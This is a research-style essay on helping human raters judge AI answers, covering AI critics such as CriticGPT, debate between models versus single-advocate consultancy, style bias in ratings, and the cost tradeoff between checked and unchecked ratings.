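A critique lists an answer's faults and leaves the verdict to the rater. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested some (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. They had contractors hide bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors could run the code and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Contractors working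 with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers that had been rated flawless. The comparison overstates the effect of reading a critique, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group.

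Most raters have to pick the better answer, which is a different task from finding faults. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to say which of two programs was correct, without running either. Critiques did not help them significantly. The problems were hard enough that the critic missed the bugs too.

Critics also tend to find fault with everything. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed flawed claims, and one of the researchers checked 100 of the reviews by hand. All 100 contained criticism, but only 44 identified the real flaw. A rater who can't check the criticisms may just count them. A programme can measure its critic's tendency to find fault by running it on answers known to be correct.

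Even a brief suggestion can shift ratings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a model's suggestions. So showing raters a model's opinion on matters of taste may replace their preferences with the model's.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite assigned answers over several rounds, and a judge decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy in experiments from 2023 and 2024, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). When people played the consultant,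 many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, however. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier debates helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judges could not see, but otherwise gave them no consistent advantage over answering unaided.

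Their own experiments used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took at most about three minutes to read. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single advocate.

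The starting point was low partly by design, because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate significantly corrected these judges' answers as a group, but with roughly a hundred judges per condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The final gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised the result to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges did not help.

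Other studies have tried a single round of opposing arguments:

- In Si and colleagues' experiment, arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong, but cost 14 points when it was right. On those figures, showing both sides pays only if the explanation would be wrong more than 40% of the time.
- Recchia and colleagues found a benefit when the model was wrong and no clear loss when it was right. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, not a significant difference.
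- In the Google trial, debate did not cause over-reliance, but people did significantly worse with it than with quoted evidence.

Debate therefore seems most useful when the model is often wrong and no source can settle the question. When a source can, quoting it is simpler and better supported.

### Does checking reduce the effect of style?

None of these human experiments can show whether helping raters check an answer reduces their taste for polish, because none varied both the answer's style and the help raters received. Zhu and colleagues came closest when they tested rewritten justifications, but their raters were language models, and they changed the style of the justification, not of the answer. The accuracy gains in the other experiments may have come entirely from raters understanding the facts better, with their taste for polish unchanged.

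In the worked example for the matched test, correctness added 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing an answer and polish added 0.4. Suppose an aid doubles the effect of correctness and doesn't change the effect of polish.

| Pair of answers | Choice measured | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong, equally polished | Right answer | 73% | 88% |
| Right but rough, wrong but polished | Right answer | 65% | 83% |
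| Both right, one polished | Polished answer | 60% | 60% |

When raters have the means to check an answer, they make far fewer mistakes and are less often won over by a wrong answer because it is polished. But when both answers are right, they favour the polished one exactly as often as before, even when asked which is more accurate. A reward model trained on their choices will learn that preference.

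A programme can measure the effect of its checking aid by running the matched test with and without the aid. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the last row would take about 1,500 independent ratings in each condition. The witness experiments give some reason to expect a fall, because people stopped favouring a confident witness once they had evidence of an error.

The aid may bring the bias back. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of critiques, so the contractors' preferences in style could have shaped how it writes. They acknowledge that style affects such ratings, and that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. A critic may also judge answers by their style. A programme can test for this by giving the critic plain and formal versions of the same correct answer and counting the faults it reports in each.

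Raters who see two opposing explanations may judge the prose of the arguments. When Si and colleagues asked workers how they had decided, the most common reason was that one side's case was stronger. One worker distrusted an explanation that seemed "trying too hard". Debate has an advantage here because one model writes both sides under the same word limit, which should make them about equally polished. That advantage disappears if the judge also sees the original answers in different styles.

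This problem affects quoted sources less, because the model selects the passages but doesn't write them. Separate scores for correctness and style would still be useful, since raters may favor good prose even when they have evidence about the facts.

### Fewer checked ratings or more unchecked ones

Checking takes time that a programme could use to collect more ratings. This example uses invented numbers. Two models answer the same questions, and the more polished one should win 48% of comparisons on accuracy. Unchecked ratings take two minutes each and raise its win rate by a fixed four percentage points. Checked ratings take ten minutes each and are unbiased. All ratings are independent.

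If b is the bias in percentage points and n is the number of ratings, the typical error in the estimated share is

√(b² + 2,500/n)

More ratings shrink the second term but leave b² as it was.

| Rating time | Unchecked ratings | Typical error | Checked ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 300 | 4.9 points | 60 | 6.5 points |
| 21 hours | 630 | 4.5 points | 126 | 4.5 points |
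| 200 hours | 6,000 | 4.1 points | 1,200 | 1.4 points |

With only ten hours, unchecked ratings are the better choice, because the 60 checked ratings that fit in that time are too noisy. The two options are equally good at about 21 hours. With 200 hours, unchecked ratings would put the polished model's share at about 52%, with a 95% interval from roughly 50.7% to 53.3%, so the wrong model would appear to be the clear winner. Checked ratings would put the share at about 48%, with an interval from 45% to 51%, so the right model would be ahead, but not conclusively.

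Checking can be worth the money even if it is imperfect. If it removed only half of the bias, the typical error at 200 hours would be 2.5 points, well below the 4.1 points without checking. But if the unchecked bias were one point instead of four, the programme would need about 333 hours of rating time before even fully unbiased checks reduced the typical error. A small matched test beforehand can show which case is closer.
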